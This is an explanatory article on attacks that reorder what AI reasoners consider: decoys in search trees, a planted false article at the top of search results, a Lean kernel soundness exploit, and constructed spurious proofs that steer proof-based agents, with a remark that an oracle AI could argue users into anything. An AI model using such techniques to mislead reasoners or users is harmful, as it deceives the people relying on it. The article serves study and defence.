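# Adversarial manipulation of the order in which AI reasoners consider hypotheses

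## How search order can decide what a reasoner concludes

Adversarial manipulation of search order is an attack on AI systems that reason by trying possible answers. The attacker arranges a system's inputs so that the system reaches a misleading conclusion before the correct one. The attack works on systems that consider candidates one at a time and stop before considering them all. Chess programs, route planners, theorem provers and language models reading search results all do this in some form.

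Reasoners stop early because there are too many candidates to check. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist Herbert Simon estimated that sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game, eight by each side, allow about 10^24 legal continuations. In two test positions, he found that a player who looked only for a clearly won position could get by with examining fewer than 100 of them. Simon proposed that people often choose this way, considering alternatives in sequence and settling on the first satisfactory one. *Search and Satisficing* (Dean 2017) illustrates the idea with a buyer at a car lot. The buyer lists what the car must have (an automatic gearbox, a five-star safety rating, a price under $10,000), then checks the cars one at a time and buys the first that meets every requirement.

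The car lot example illustrates most of the subject's terms. The *search order* is the sequence in which the buyer looks at the cars. The buyer's list is the *checker*, the test that a candidate must pass. "Buy the first car that passes" is the *stopping rule*, the condition for ending the search and acting. The buyer's free afternoon is the *budget*; for a machine, the budget is a number of steps, seconds or tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes). A buyer who goes straight to the small hatchbacks because cheap cars tend to be parked there is using a *search heuristic*, a rule or learned score that decides which candidate comes next. A dealer who has seen the list can park his worst qualifying car by the gate so that the buyer sees it first.

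Simon noticed how much a choice can depend on the order in which options are considered, though he was not writing about manipulation. If a chess player has two ways to force mate, he wrote, nobody can easily predict which one the player will choose, because there is no theory of the order in which players examine moves. Selling a house is different, because the offers arrive in a definite sequence. A seller who will accept anything over $15,000 and is offered $16,000 on Monday never receives the $25,000 offer that would have come on Tuesday. An attacker can often predict a computer program's choice more easily than Simon could predict a chess player's, because the program specifies exactly the order in which it examines options.

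Search heuristics also make the attacker's job easier. If correct answers were scattered at random, no rule for choosing the next candidate would beat any other, so a heuristic helps only if good candidates share some feature that the reasoner can detect before doing the full check. An attacker can give a wrong candidate that feature so that the reasoner considers it sooner.

### Three search methods on one tree

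Computer scientists usually draw a search as a tree. The tree in this example has 127 nodes, starting with a root at depth 0 and branching in two at each level down to 64 leaves at depth 6. Each node is a candidate conclusion, and the nodes below it develop it further. The correct conclusion is somewhere at depth 4 in the right half. The leftmost leaf holds a *decoy*, an input that an attacker has planted to make the reasoner reach a misleading conclusion early. The checker is poor and accepts both the decoy and the correct conclusion, and the reasoner stops at whichever it meets first.

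*Depth-first search* follows one line of thought to its end before it tries the next. If it always takes the left branch first, it examines the root, goes straight down the left edge, and stops at the seventh node, which is the decoy. Without the decoy, it would have examined the root and the whole left half, 64 nodes in all, before anything on the right.

*Breadth-first search* examines all candidates of one length or depth before any longer or deeper one. Depths 0 to 4 hold 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 nodes, so the search meets the correct conclusion by the 31st node at the latest. The decoy at the leftmost leaf comes 64th, and the attack fails. The attacker has an easy reply, though. Breadth-first search favours short conclusions, so a decoy moved up to depth 3 lies among the first 15 nodes, and the search examines all of those before it touches depth 4. (Breadth-first search is also expensive,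 since each further level of this tree doubles the work.)

| Search order | Reaches the correct conclusion at node | Reaches a decoy at the leftmost leaf at node | Reaches a decoy at the leftmost node of depth 3 at node |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth-first, left branch first | 68 to 121 | 7 | 4 |
| Depth-first, right branch first | 5 to 58 | 127 | 113 |
| Breadth-first, left to right | 24 to 31 | 64 | 8 |

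*Best-first search* always examines the candidate with the highest heuristic score next, so the shape of the tree no longer determines the order. If the heuristic scores the path to the correct conclusion highest at every step, the search reaches that conclusion at the fifth node. If an attacker raises the scores along the left edge, the search reaches the decoy at the seventh node, as left-first depth-first search did. A good heuristic saves a great deal of work, but it also gives the attacker a specific target.

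### What an attacker may want

The attacker in the tree wanted the reasoner to accept a decoy first. For that to happen, the decoy must come early in the search order and pass the checker.

Other attackers only want to delay the reasoner. If the left-first depth-first reasoner has a budget of 50 nodes, the decoy no longer has to pass any test, because the reasoner uses all 50 nodes in the left half and never examines a candidate on the right. The attacker only has to make the left half large enough or, against best-first search, make it look promising enough to use up the budget. The harm depends on what the reasoner does when the budget runs out.

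Some reasoners hold a degree of belief in a conclusion and revise it as statements come in, rather than ever accepting it outright. An attacker can try to move that belief by showing them true statements in a chosen order. Suppose that a good product gets a favourable review two times in three and a bad product one time in three, and that the reasoner starts at even odds. By Bayes' rule, each favourable review doubles the odds that the product is good, and each unfavourable one halves them. Six genuine reviews, three of each kind, therefore leave the odds where they began. But after three reviews, the odds are 8 to 1, a probability of 89 percent, if the favourable ones came first, and the probability is only 11 percent if the unfavourable ones did. If the reasoner must act after three reviews, an attacker who controls the order can choose which of these probabilities it acts on, even though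 every review is genuine.

A reasoner that read all six reviews would avoid this problem, because their order would no longer affect its conclusion. A reasoner that knew someone had picked the order would also be harder to mislead, because it would learn little from three good reviews in a row. But reading everything is possible only when the list is finite, and some lists, such as the true statements of mathematics, are infinite.

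### What a sound checker stops

A checker is *sound* if it never passes a false candidate. With a sound checker, no search order can make the reasoner accept a false conclusion. If a false candidate comes first, it fails the test and the reasoner moves on to the next candidate, having taken one extra step.

Suppose *t* correct candidates and *f* false ones would pass the checker. If the reasoner examines the candidates in random order and accepts the first that passes, the accepted candidate is false with probability *f*/(*t* + *f*). A larger search budget makes it more likely that some candidate passes, but doesn't change this probability. If *f* is at least 1, an attacker who controls the order can raise the probability to 1 by putting one of these false candidates first. A sound checker passes no false candidates, so *f* and the probability are both 0 in every order.

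The random case has been a practical problem for some time. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied language models that write programs until one passes a set of unit tests, which run the program on a few known inputs. They then ran the passing programs through a much more thorough set of hidden tests. Programs from weaker models failed the hidden tests more often, and further sampling could not lower the failure rate. When the researchers penalized each faulty program that passed the unit tests, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even with no penalty for computation. They contrast unit tests, and language models acting as judges, with proof checkers, which they treat as never passing a wrong answer.

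None of their programs came from an attacker, and an error rate measured on ordinary candidates is a poor guide to the error rate on candidates designed to pass the check. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), on how to divide computation between producing answers and checking them, advises measuring a checker's error rate again whenever the source of the candidates changes. That advice applies when an attacker plants inputs, because the attacker is a new source.

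Proof checkers can have bugs. Lean is a language for writing mathematical proofs, and a small trusted program called the kernel checks every step. The release notes of Lean (2026) for 28 July describe a bug that let malicious code make the kernel accept a proof of any statement, including a contradiction. Three days earlier, Ramana Kumar had used the bug, with AI assistance, to publish a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers; skybrian quotes the developers' account in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The developers pushed a fix one hour after the formal report. A separate checker called nanoda did not share the bug, but Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both the kernel's bug and an unrelated one in nanoda, so using two independent checkers is good protection against accidents but weaker protection against someone who studies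 both.

Lean's defences are now much stronger. De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that users can recheck a proof with four additional kernels. One of them, con-leche, comes with a formal proof that it accepts no contradiction, assuming that the set theory behind the proof contains none. Breitner, who supervised the AI that wrote con-leche, says in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless somebody asked it to. An attacker therefore now has very little chance of getting a false statement past the checkers for formal proofs, but few other domains have comparable checks.

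Soundness also guarantees only that what passes is true, not that it answers the question. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) treats these as separate matters. The proof, released in November 2026, ran to 17 million lines of Lean. Several checkers confirmed that it was valid. Separately, two comparison tools confirmed that its final theorem was exactly the Riemann hypothesis as stated in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. The kernel would also have accepted a valid proof of a slightly different theorem.

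A true conclusion can mislead even when it is about the right subject. In formal logic, a statement of the form "if A, then B" counts as true whenever A is false. A program that is not going to take some action can therefore validly prove that the action would lead to disaster, and that proof may be why it does not take the action. Logicians and decision theorists use the term *spurious proof* for a logically valid proof about an action's outcome that holds only because the agent will not take that action. A 2012 thought experiment about a tournament of programs made spurious proofs a question of security.

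Search order can also lead a reasoner to accept a valid but poor plan. The checker in the car lot tests only whether a car is good enough, not whether there is a better one two rows back, so the dealer by the gate makes the sale without deceiving anybody about the car. Simon's house seller can be manipulated in another way. He starts with a high acceptance price and gradually lowers it if the offers disappoint him. A buyer could have a few friends bid low in the first week and then make a mediocre offer in the second. The early bids would lower the seller's acceptance price, so the order of the offers would change his rule for when to stop searching.

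Finally, a reasoner that runs out of budget may return its best-scoring candidate so far, take a default action, or report that it found nothing. An attacker can sometimes succeed just by triggering this fallback. If a mail filter delivers every message it has not finished examining, a sender can get past it by making a message slow to examine, however good the filter's checks are. Holding those messages back prevents this, but the same sender can then use delay to block honest mail.

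### What an attacker knows and can change

An attacker who has the full program can run a copy in private, watch which candidate it examines at each step, and place the decoy accordingly. An attacker who knows only the search heuristic can tell which candidates will score well but has to guess at the rest of the program's behavior. *Adversarial Planning* (Vie, Sheatsley and colleagues, 2022) describes attacks on software that plans routes and sequences of actions, and it ranks attackers by similar differences in knowledge. The best-informed attacker knows the heuristic and the next state the agent will move to. A less informed one knows the heuristic and assumes that the agent will move to the state with the best score, which may be wrong if the search has a random element. The least informed attacker knows the agent's starting or current state and its goal, but not how it plans.

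An *adaptive attacker* may not know the search order at first, but observes the reasoner's behaviour or its defence and adjusts the planted inputs. In the tree example, breadth-first search defeated the decoy at the leftmost leaf, so the attacker moved the decoy to depth 3, where it succeeded. Fixed decoys alone are therefore a fairly easy test of a defence.

Attackers can add, remove or reorder inputs. Publishing a false web page adds an input. In Vie and colleagues' work, attackers remove actions from the planner's list of options, either before it starts planning or while the agent is carrying out its plan. They may want to cause a less efficient plan, a longer computation or no plan at all. An attacker who pushes an existing page up the search rankings reorders the inputs without changing their content.

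Of these, only reordering isolates the effect of search order. If an attacker blows up the one short bridge, every planner takes the long way round, however well or badly it searches. That attack succeeds by changing which routes are available, so its success doesn't show that search order affected the result.

### A test for an order effect

To test whether any reported attack depends on search order, researchers can rerun the reasoner with the same inputs, checker, stopping rule and budget, change only the order in which it examines the inputs, and see whether its conclusion changes.

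The tree passes the test because depth-first search that takes the right branch first reaches the correct conclusion by the 58th node and would reach the decoy, at the leftmost leaf, last. If the attacker had instead deleted the correct conclusion, so that only the decoy could pass the checker, any search with enough budget would end at the decoy regardless of search order. Passing the test does not make "right branch first" a defence, because an attacker who learned of the switch would plant the next decoy on the right.

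In experiments, the effect of search order on the conclusion will often be a matter of degree. To work out how many attempts were worth making, Stroebl and colleagues kept the same 200 programs for each task and shuffled their order 1,000 times. They wanted an average, but the same method can measure an order effect. Suppose that three correct programs and one faulty one pass the unit tests, and that the search returns the first program that passes. It then returns the faulty program in a quarter of runs if the order is random, and in every run if an attacker chooses the order. Controlling the order therefore raises the attacker's success rate by 75 percentage points.

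Published attacks seldom compare the effects of the same content in different positions. In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) gave language models a search tool and questions about an invented world, and placed one false article at the top of the first page of results. The accuracy of GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, fell from 65.1 percent without the false article to 18.2 percent with it, although the model could search and read further for up to 100 rounds. This drop combines the effect of the article's claims with the effect of its position. Separating them would require another run with the same article in fifth or tenth place. Shah and Ozgur make no claim about lower positions, and they offer over-reliance on the top result as a hypothesis. If accuracy fell just as far with the article in tenth place, the problem would be that the model believed the article regardless of its position,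 and shuffling the results would not help.

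## A decision program misled by a valid proof

Spurious proofs became a security question through a thought experiment by orthonormal, a writer on LessWrong, the online forum where much of the work on this problem first appeared. In *Decision Theories* (2012), orthonormal asks what program a contestant should submit to a tournament where programs meet one-on-one in a series of games. Each program can read the other's source code and the code of the game. Each chooses one of several outputs, and the two outputs together determine what the programmers win. The programs keep no memory between games and cannot rewrite themselves.

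One obvious entry, which orthonormal calls naive decision theory, uses a sound proof checker and searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I output *a*, I get *u*". Once it has such a proof for every possible output, it gives the output with the largest *u*. If it fails to find one for some output, it plays its part of a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player would gain by switching alone.

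Suppose this program plays a game with no opponent, in which output *a* pays $1 and output *b* pays $10. It should prove both facts and output *b*. But it could just as consistently prove that it will output *a*, that *a* pays $1, and that "if I output *b*, I get $0", and then output *a*. The proof about *b* is spurious. The statement is true only because the program doesn't output *b*, and the program rejects *b* because of the proof.

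A spurious proof can only make an action look bad. If the program had first proved "if I output *b*, I get a million dollars", it would have output *b* and received $10. Its proof system would then have proved a falsehood, which a sound system cannot do. So the attacker's decoy has to understate what the better action pays.

As orthonormal points out, the order in which the program looks for proofs is part of the program, so it affects which of these statements the program can prove at all. In the car lot, parking the cars in a different order changes which one the buyer sees first, but not which ones meet his requirements. When a program reasons about itself, changing the search order can create a decoy or remove one.

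Orthonormal suggests that if a contestant published his program before the tournament, other programmers could exploit this weakness by writing opponents that lead the program to spurious proofs about every move except the one that suits them. A commenter worked out what this would take in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player either cooperates or defects. Suppose mutual cooperation pays each player $10 and mutual defection $1, while a lone defector gets $11 and the other player gets nothing. If the opponent is going to defect, the program can prove that cooperating pays $0. It will cooperate anyway if it has also proved that defecting pays some negative amount.

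The same commenter proposed a repair and then withdrew it. The repaired program acts as soon as it has proved that one output pays at least *u* and that every other output pays at most *u*. It soon proves that cooperating pays at least $0. If it then finds a spurious proof that defecting pays −$1 before it finds the genuine proof that cooperating pays exactly $0, it cooperates and the opponent takes the $11. If it finds the genuine proof first, it defects.

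None of this explains how an opponent could make the program find the spurious proof first, and orthonormal admitted in the comments that the idea was speculative. The prover orthonormal had in mind was like a chess program, searching depth-first through possible proofs with a heuristic to guide it. The opponent's code would contain the ingredients of an easy spurious proof where the prover looks early, and something else in the code would keep the prover from reaching the genuine proof. But orthonormal had no strong intuition about how to fool a prover that simply enumerates and checks all proofs up to some length. Planting a finished proof would also be difficult, because the proof would have to describe what the program does after reading that very proof, so the more the program reads, the longer the proof must be.

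### Löb's theorem and the choice between 5 and 10

The way round this obstacle is a result in logic called Löb's theorem. It concerns formal systems such as Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Since programs and proofs can be coded as numbers, PA can also express statements about what a program outputs and about what PA itself can prove. Löb's theorem covers any such statement φ:

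*If PA proves "if PA proves φ, then φ is true", then PA proves φ.*

The theorem implies that PA can prove "if PA proves φ, then φ is true" only for statements φ that it proves anyway. This is surprising at first, since PA's proofs are reliable and one might expect it to prove this for every φ. If PA proved it for φ = "0 = 1", for example, PA would also prove that 0 = 1. In most of mathematics, the theorem limits what a system can prove about itself. For a program that acts on proofs, it also guarantees that certain proofs exist. If PA can prove that a proof that the program will do something would cause the program to do it, then such a proof exists.

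Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, sets out how this goes wrong for an agent that gets 5 for one action and 10 for another. (UDT is updateless decision theory, in which an agent considers what would follow if its own algorithm gave a certain output.) Call the two actions "taking 5" and "taking 10". The argument runs as follows:

1. PA proves "if the agent takes 5, it gets 5", and the agent finds this proof.
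2. Suppose that PA proves that the agent takes 5.
3. Then PA also proves that the agent does not take 10, because the agent takes only one action.
4. Then PA proves "if the agent takes 10, it gets 0", because the first half is false.
5. The agent finds this proof before any proof that taking 10 pays something else.
6. The agent compares 5 with 0 and takes 5.

So if PA proves that the agent takes 5, then the agent takes 5. PA can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem it also proves that the agent takes 5. Since PA proves only true statements, the agent does take 5.

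Steps 1 and 5 are the weak points, and Benson-Tilsen flags both. PA must prove that the agent will find the relevant proof, not just that the proof exists, and in step 5 it must also prove that the agent will find it before a competing proof. If these steps always worked, the same argument with the actions swapped would prove that the agent takes 10, and PA would be inconsistent. The 5-and-10 problem, as decision theorists call it, therefore arises only for some search orders, and only when the agent's proof system can prove enough about that order.

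### A searcher that returns only the spurious proof

Vladimir Slepnev turned the idea into a complete attack. Writing as cousin_it (2012), in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, he credits Benja Fallenstein with having first noticed that spurious proofs were a problem. His construction has three programs:

- *U* is the game. It runs the agent *A* on whatever proof *Q* returns. It pays 5 if *A* takes action 1 and 10 if *A* takes any other action.
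- *A* is the agent. It receives a proof and checks it. If the proof validly shows, for some action *a* and number *u*, that taking *a* pays *u* and not taking *a* pays at most *u*, then *A* takes *a*. Otherwise, *A* works out what to do by its own means.
- *Q* is the searcher. It goes through all possible proofs until it finds one of the statement *X*, and returns it.

*X* is the statement "if *A* takes action 1 when given *Q*'s proof, then *U* returns 5, and if *A* does not, then *U* returns at most 5". Anyone who reads the game's code would call the second half wrong, because *U* returns 10 for the other actions.

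Slepnev's first attempt gave *A* a fixed proof and had no *Q*. It failed because, as had come up in the comments, the proof would have needed to contain a statement about *A* reading that proof, and so to contain itself. *Q* solves the problem because its code is short, so *X* can refer to "the proof that *Q* returns" without spelling that proof out. *Q* and *X* must refer to each other, which programmers can arrange by quining, a technique that gives a program access to its own source code.

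Now suppose that *X* is provable. Then *Q* finds the proof and passes it to *A*. The proof is valid and has the form that *A* looks for, so *A* takes action 1 and *U* gives 5, which makes the first half of *X* true. The second half is also true, because it applies only if *A* does not take action 1. So if *X* is provable, *X* is true. This argument can be formalized in the proof system, so by Löb's theorem *X* is provable. *Q* therefore finds a proof, and *A* takes action 1 and receives 5 when it could have had 10.

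The proof is valid, and *A* has checked it. Slepnev concludes that returning only valid proofs does not make a searcher safe for this kind of agent, because valid proofs can lead the agent to take arbitrary actions. Vladimir Nesov, who had worked on these agents with him, explained in the comments that *Q* is dangerous because it skips every natural argument until it finds a spurious one, which the agent then acts on. An ordinary searcher accepts whichever proof it finds. Nesov also warned that an "oracle" AI, a system that only answers questions, could argue its user into anything without ever returning an invalid argument.

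The attack does depend on *A* reading *Q*'s proof first. Suppose that *A* began with its own search and looked for a proof that action 2 is best. The game's code yields one in a few lines, because action 2 pays 10 and nothing pays more. *A* would take action 2, *X* would be false, and *Q* would search forever for a proof that does not exist. So Slepnev's result is a strong one against an agent that lets somebody else search for its proofs, and it leaves open whether an attacker can mislead an agent that searches for itself. (*Q* is also very slow, since it enumerates all proofs. Slepnev had tried to write a version that builds the spurious proof directly, and failed.)

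### Making the genuine proof longer

Slepnev gives a reason to doubt that genuine proofs are simpler than spurious ones, and therefore that an agent would find the genuine proof in time by examining the shortest proofs first. Suppose somebody adds a long and complicated computation to the branch of the game that pays 10, just before the payment. Any genuine proof that action 2 pays 10 now has to work through the computation, while the spurious proof for action 1 can ignore that branch and so stays about as long as before. An agent that starts with the actions likely to have short proofs could then find the spurious proof first, even if nobody meant to mislead it. If the long branch ends by paying 0 instead, the agent may choose correctly because of a spurious proof.

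This attack needs no access to the agent's prover. In the tournament, the agent has to reason about the opponent's code, which the opponent can make as tedious as he likes. An attacker could also interfere with the proof system. In the comments on an earlier post, *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011), a reader suggested treating an implication as silly if the quickest way to prove it is to refute its first half. Slepnev replied that he could defeat such a criterion by tweaking the formal system to make some proofs longer than others.

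It is easier to show that padding could slow down a genuine proof than to show that it would make an agent choose wrongly. After Slepnev posted his construction, orthonormal asked whether a game could guarantee that an agent searching proofs in order of length finds a particular spurious proof first. Slepnev did not know, and a commenter called gRR then tried several times to write such a game.

One of them, gRR's game, failed. It first searched for a proof that action 1 was best and, if it found one, paid 5 for action 1 and nothing for the rest. gRR withdrew it after realising that the search would always succeed, whichever agent was playing. Action 1 would then have been the best choice, so an agent that took it would not have been misled. The game changed the payoffs, much as the attacker who blows up a bridge changes the routes.

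In gRR's last version, the agent goes through PA's proofs in order of length and acts on the first one that proves some action is best. The game has its own prover, which uses PA plus the assumption that PA is consistent. It searches up to some very large length for a proof that the agent takes action 1. If the prover finds one, action 1 gives 5 and every other action gives 0. Otherwise, action 2 gives 10 and every other action gives 0. gRR argued in eleven steps, ending with Löb's theorem, that the agent takes action 1.

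In the main text of *Decision Theories*, orthonormal reports this as a proof that malicious game code can fool an agent with a good prover. But Slepnev correctly objected to the second step. It assumes that if "action 1 yields *u* and anything else yields less" is true for some *u*, then no statement of the form "action 2 yields *v* and anything else yields at most *v*" can be true. Both can be true if the agent takes action 2 and gets 0. The statement about action 2 is then true with *v* = 0. The statement about action 1 is also true, with *u* = 1, because its claim about action 1 is a conditional whose first half is false, and 0 is less than 1. The whole discussion began with this same problem. Nobody in the thread repaired the step, so neither Slepnev nor gRR proved that padding works against a shortest-first prover, though it remains a plausible attack.

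### Search order with an unlimited budget

These problems can persist even when the agent's search has no limit. Benson-Tilsen studied such an agent, which has a provability oracle, an imaginary device that correctly determines whether PA proves any given statement. For each action, the agent goes through a list of possible payoffs in a fixed order, checking whether PA proves that if it takes the action, it gets that payoff. It stores the first payoff that passes this check and moves on to the next action. At the end, it takes the action with the highest stored payoff, choosing the higher-numbered action if there is a tie. Benson-Tilsen also assumes that the game is transparent, meaning that PA can prove the true payoff of every action.

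He first shows that the agent stores either an action's true payoff or the first payoff on its list. If PA cannot prove that the agent avoids the action, only the true payoff passes the agent's test, because proofs of two different payoffs would together prove that the agent avoids the action. If PA can prove that the agent avoids the action, every payoff passes, so the agent stores the first one it tested.

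The agent's choice therefore depends only on the true payoffs and on the first payoff it tests for each action. Benson-Tilsen says that one action *dominates* another if its true payoff and its first-tested payoff are both higher than the other's first-tested payoff. His rule is that the agent takes the one action that dominates every better action and that no worse action dominates. With two actions, the agent takes the worse one exactly when it dominates the better one.

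Here is what the theorem gives when the two actions pay 5 and 10:

| First payoff tested for the action paying 5 | First payoff tested for the action paying 10 | What the agent gets |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 |

In the top row, the agent tests 5 first for the lower action and 0 first for the higher one. If PA proves that the agent does not take 10, the agent stores 0 for that action. It stores 5 for the other in any case, because 5 is both its true payoff and the first on its list. Since 5 beats 0, the agent does not take 10. A proof that the agent does not take 10 would therefore make its conclusion true, and by Löb's theorem PA contains such a proof.

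In the bottom row, the agent tests a payoff of 10 first for both actions. If PA proved that the agent does not take 10, the agent would store a payoff of 10 for taking it, and the other action's stored payoff could at most equal that. If the better action is numbered higher, so that it wins ties, the agent would then take 10 after all. PA would have proved something false, which it never does, so there is no such proof. The agent stores the true payoff of 10 for taking 10, and takes it.

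If the agent tests 0 first for both actions, it chooses whichever action is numbered higher, whether that is taking 10 or taking 5.

This case isolates the order effect better than any other in this early literature, because the agent, the actions, their payoffs and the oracle stay the same from row to row, and the budget is infinite. Someone who could only rearrange the agent's lists of payoffs could halve its winnings without the oracle ever confirming a false statement.

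### Playing chicken with the universe

The trouble starts when an agent proves what it will do, but orthonormal rejects the idea of stopping it from deriving any statement about its own output. The prover can still derive a harmless-looking statement about numbers that encodes the forbidden one, and no program can recognise every such encoding of itself.

The remedy that caught on was to have the agent look for such proofs and act against them. In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, Slepnev wrote up an idea that he and Nesov had developed. Before comparing payoffs, the agent checks whether it can prove that it will not take some action, and if it can, it takes that action at once. They call this "playing chicken with the universe". If the oracle finds no such proof, the agent looks for a provable payoff for each action and chooses the action with the highest one.

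This works because it keeps a sound proof system from proving a wrong payoff for an action. Suppose the system proved a payoff of 42 when the true payoff is a million. It also proves the true payoff. The two results contradict each other if the agent takes the action, so the system proves that the agent does not take it. But the first step then makes the agent take it, so the system has proved a falsehood, which a sound system cannot do.

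The rule removes the decoys and leaves one provable payoff for each action, which the agent will find regardless of search order. A sound system never triggers the rule, so the order in which the agent checks its actions for such proofs does not matter either.

Benson-Tilsen shows that the rule amounts to a particular search order in his model. Let the agent begin every list with infinity, a payoff higher than any real one. If PA proved that the agent avoids some action, the agent would store infinity for it. It would then take that action or another with infinity stored, and in either case it would be taking an action that PA had proved it would not take. So PA proves nothing of the sort, and the agent stores only true payoffs. (If there is a highest possible payoff, beginning every list with that one works too, as the bottom row of the table illustrates.)

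He then argues that no other order is safe for an agent that does not know the payoffs in advance. Let A be the action whose first-tested payoff is lowest, and suppose that payoff is finite, such as 100. Another action, B, may really pay 101. B's true payoff is then above 100 and its first-tested payoff is at least 100, so apart from ties B dominates A, and the agent will never take A, even though A might pay a thousand or a million. When payoffs have no upper limit, only an order that starts with infinity for every action avoids this.

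Benson-Tilsen soon replaced the paper with a more general result that does not depend on the agent working through lists. It covers any agent that consults an oracle about the consequences of its actions and reaches a decision whatever the oracle answers. If such an agent does as well as possible in every simple game, where each action has a fixed payoff, it must follow the chicken rule for each action in turn and otherwise take the action with the highest provable payoff. Its choice of which action to check next can depend only on the payoffs of the actions it has already checked.

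Real programs have no oracle, but *A model of UDT without proof limits* (2012), also by Slepnev, describes an agent that needs only a finite search. The agent looks for proofs until it has proved one payoff for each action, and notes the length *L* of the longest proof it used. It then searches all proofs shorter than 10^*L* for a proof that it will not take some action. If it finds one, it takes that action. Suppose the agent has found a spurious proof that an action pays 0, and the genuine proof that it pays 10 is well under 10^*L* in length. The two combine into a proof, also shorter than 10^*L*, that the agent will not take the action. The agent's rule then makes it take the action, which contradicts the proof.

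This defence fails if the spurious proof is exponentially shorter than the genuine one. Slepnev thought somebody could probably construct a malicious game with that property, though he had not found one. A more immediate problem is that even for a proof of 100 symbols, the agent would have to search through proofs of up to 10^100 symbols, which no physical computer could do.

### Objections to the rule

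The rule sounds reckless. A commenter on *Decision Theories* gave the example of a president who proves that he will not push the nuclear button and therefore pushes it. This never happens with a sound proof system, but if the system is unsound, a false proof that the agent will not do something would make the agent do it. An attacker who found a bug like the one in Lean's kernel could trigger any action this way. But the same bug would also let the attacker forge a proof that the action earns a fortune, and even an agent without the rule would act on that proof.

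Benson-Tilsen himself did not find the rule satisfactory. An agent that follows it seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge, and it is unclear whether the agent would keep the rule if it could edit its own code. The rule is also hard to extend to agents that reason with probabilities. *Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* illustrates the self-knowledge problem with an agent that pictures a number only immediately before choosing it, so that somebody with its brain scans could demonstrate that it will take the 5. If an agent that followed the rule had those scans, it would have to take the 10, and the demonstration would be wrong.

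The most serious limitation for the tournament is the assumption that the game is transparent. If the opponent also consults an oracle, the agent may be unable to prove the payoff of any of its actions. To predict the opponent, it would have to rule out that the opponent's oracle answers yes to everything, which would happen if PA were inconsistent, and PA cannot prove its own consistency. Benson-Tilsen's theorems therefore protect an agent from its own bad search order in a simple game, but do not apply to a contest between two provers. For the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, orthonormal suggests proving only what the opponent will output in each case and then looking up the payoff in a table, and sees no way for an opponent to exploit that. But the agent then has to trust the table, and spurious proofs could still make it defect against a copy of itself.

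The rule also blocks only proofs that depend on showing that the agent will avoid an action. *A counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals* describes a misleading proof of another kind. An agent searches for a proof in PA that action 1 pays 10. It takes action 1 if it finds one, and otherwise takes action 2, which pays 5. Action 1 pays 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it is not. The misleading proof, carried out in PA, starts by supposing that the agent takes action 1. Then the search succeeded, so PA proves that action 1 pays 10. PA can also verify that the search succeeded, so it proves that the agent takes action 1 and gets 10. Since action 1 pays 10 only if PA is consistent, PA proves its own consistency, which by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem only an inconsistent system can do. So if the agent takes action 1, PA is inconsistent and action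 1 pays 0.

PA has thus proved that action 1 yields 0, without proving that the agent avoids it. The agent takes action 2 and gets 5, even though PA is consistent and action 1 would have yielded 10. According to the post, the mistake is that the reasoning runs backwards, from the agent's action to the success of the search that would have caused it.

Abram Demski's *Troll Bridge* (2019), which presents results by Sam Eisenstat, uses this kind of argument against the chicken rule. An agent can cross a bridge and gain 10, or stay put and gain nothing. It weighs its options by probability, treats whatever it can prove as certain, and follows a version of the rule that makes it cross if it gives crossing a probability of zero. If the agent crosses because of that rule, a troll will blow up the bridge and the agent will lose 10.

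Suppose the agent can prove that crossing costs it 10. If it crosses anyway, it can't be because crossing looked better than staying put, so the rule must have triggered. The troll then blows up the bridge, and crossing does cost 10. So if the agent can prove that crossing costs 10, the claim is true, and by Löb's theorem it follows that the agent can prove it. The agent therefore never crosses. It would stay put even if the explosion lost it only a millionth of a unit, because it is certain of the explosion and does not weigh it as a risk. As long as the agent's logic is consistent, the rule never triggers, and the troll never has to blow up the bridge.

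People disagree about how bad this is. One commenter thought the agent's reasoning was quite sane, since an agent that could prove crossing was a good idea would have proved its own consistency and would therefore be inconsistent. A reply compared the agent to a chess player who avoids a move because only a madman would play it, without first working out where the move leads. Demski calls this a catch-22. Without the rule, agents are vulnerable to ordinary spurious proofs, which are much more common, and with it they are vulnerable to the troll. He allows that the problem may be too hard to solve, and that agents may have to remain vulnerable to it.

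Demski reports that the same failure can occur in an agent that learns from repeated crossings and refines its beliefs about mathematics as it goes. The agent can cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 each time, until it finds the proof and stops crossing.

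## A mathematician's beliefs moved by true theorems

The agents in the previous section act only on proofs. A program in orthonormal's tournament may run out of time before it proves anything about its opponent. Levine (2026) points out in *Math for AI safety* that it may then need some graded confidence in what the opponent will do. Mathematicians are in the same position when they work on an open conjecture. *On the mechanical creation of mathematical concepts* (2025) describes a mathematician's beliefs as a web of confidences in statements, with implications linking the statements. She becomes more confident of a conjecture when she proves one of its consequences and less confident when she disproves one.

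A mathematician who checks proofs properly won't accept a false theorem, but someone who chooses which theorems she sees, and when, may still be able to move her confidence in an open conjecture. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proved that this works on a wide class of programs that update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. By showing such a program only true theorems, an attacker can push the probability it assigns to an undecided statement as close to 0 or 1 as he likes. According to Demski's follow-up post, *An Untrollable Mathematician*, the attacker can repeat this as often as he likes. Demski calls such reasoners "trollable".

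### Probabilities for unproved statements

There are two ways to be unsure what a computer will print. You may not know its input, perhaps because it came from a coin toss you didn't see, or you may know the input and the program but not have had time to work out the result. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) call the second kind *logical uncertainty* and give the example of the 87,653rd digit of π. Someone who has never computed that digit should assign about a 10 percent probability to 7, and can improve on that estimate just by thinking.

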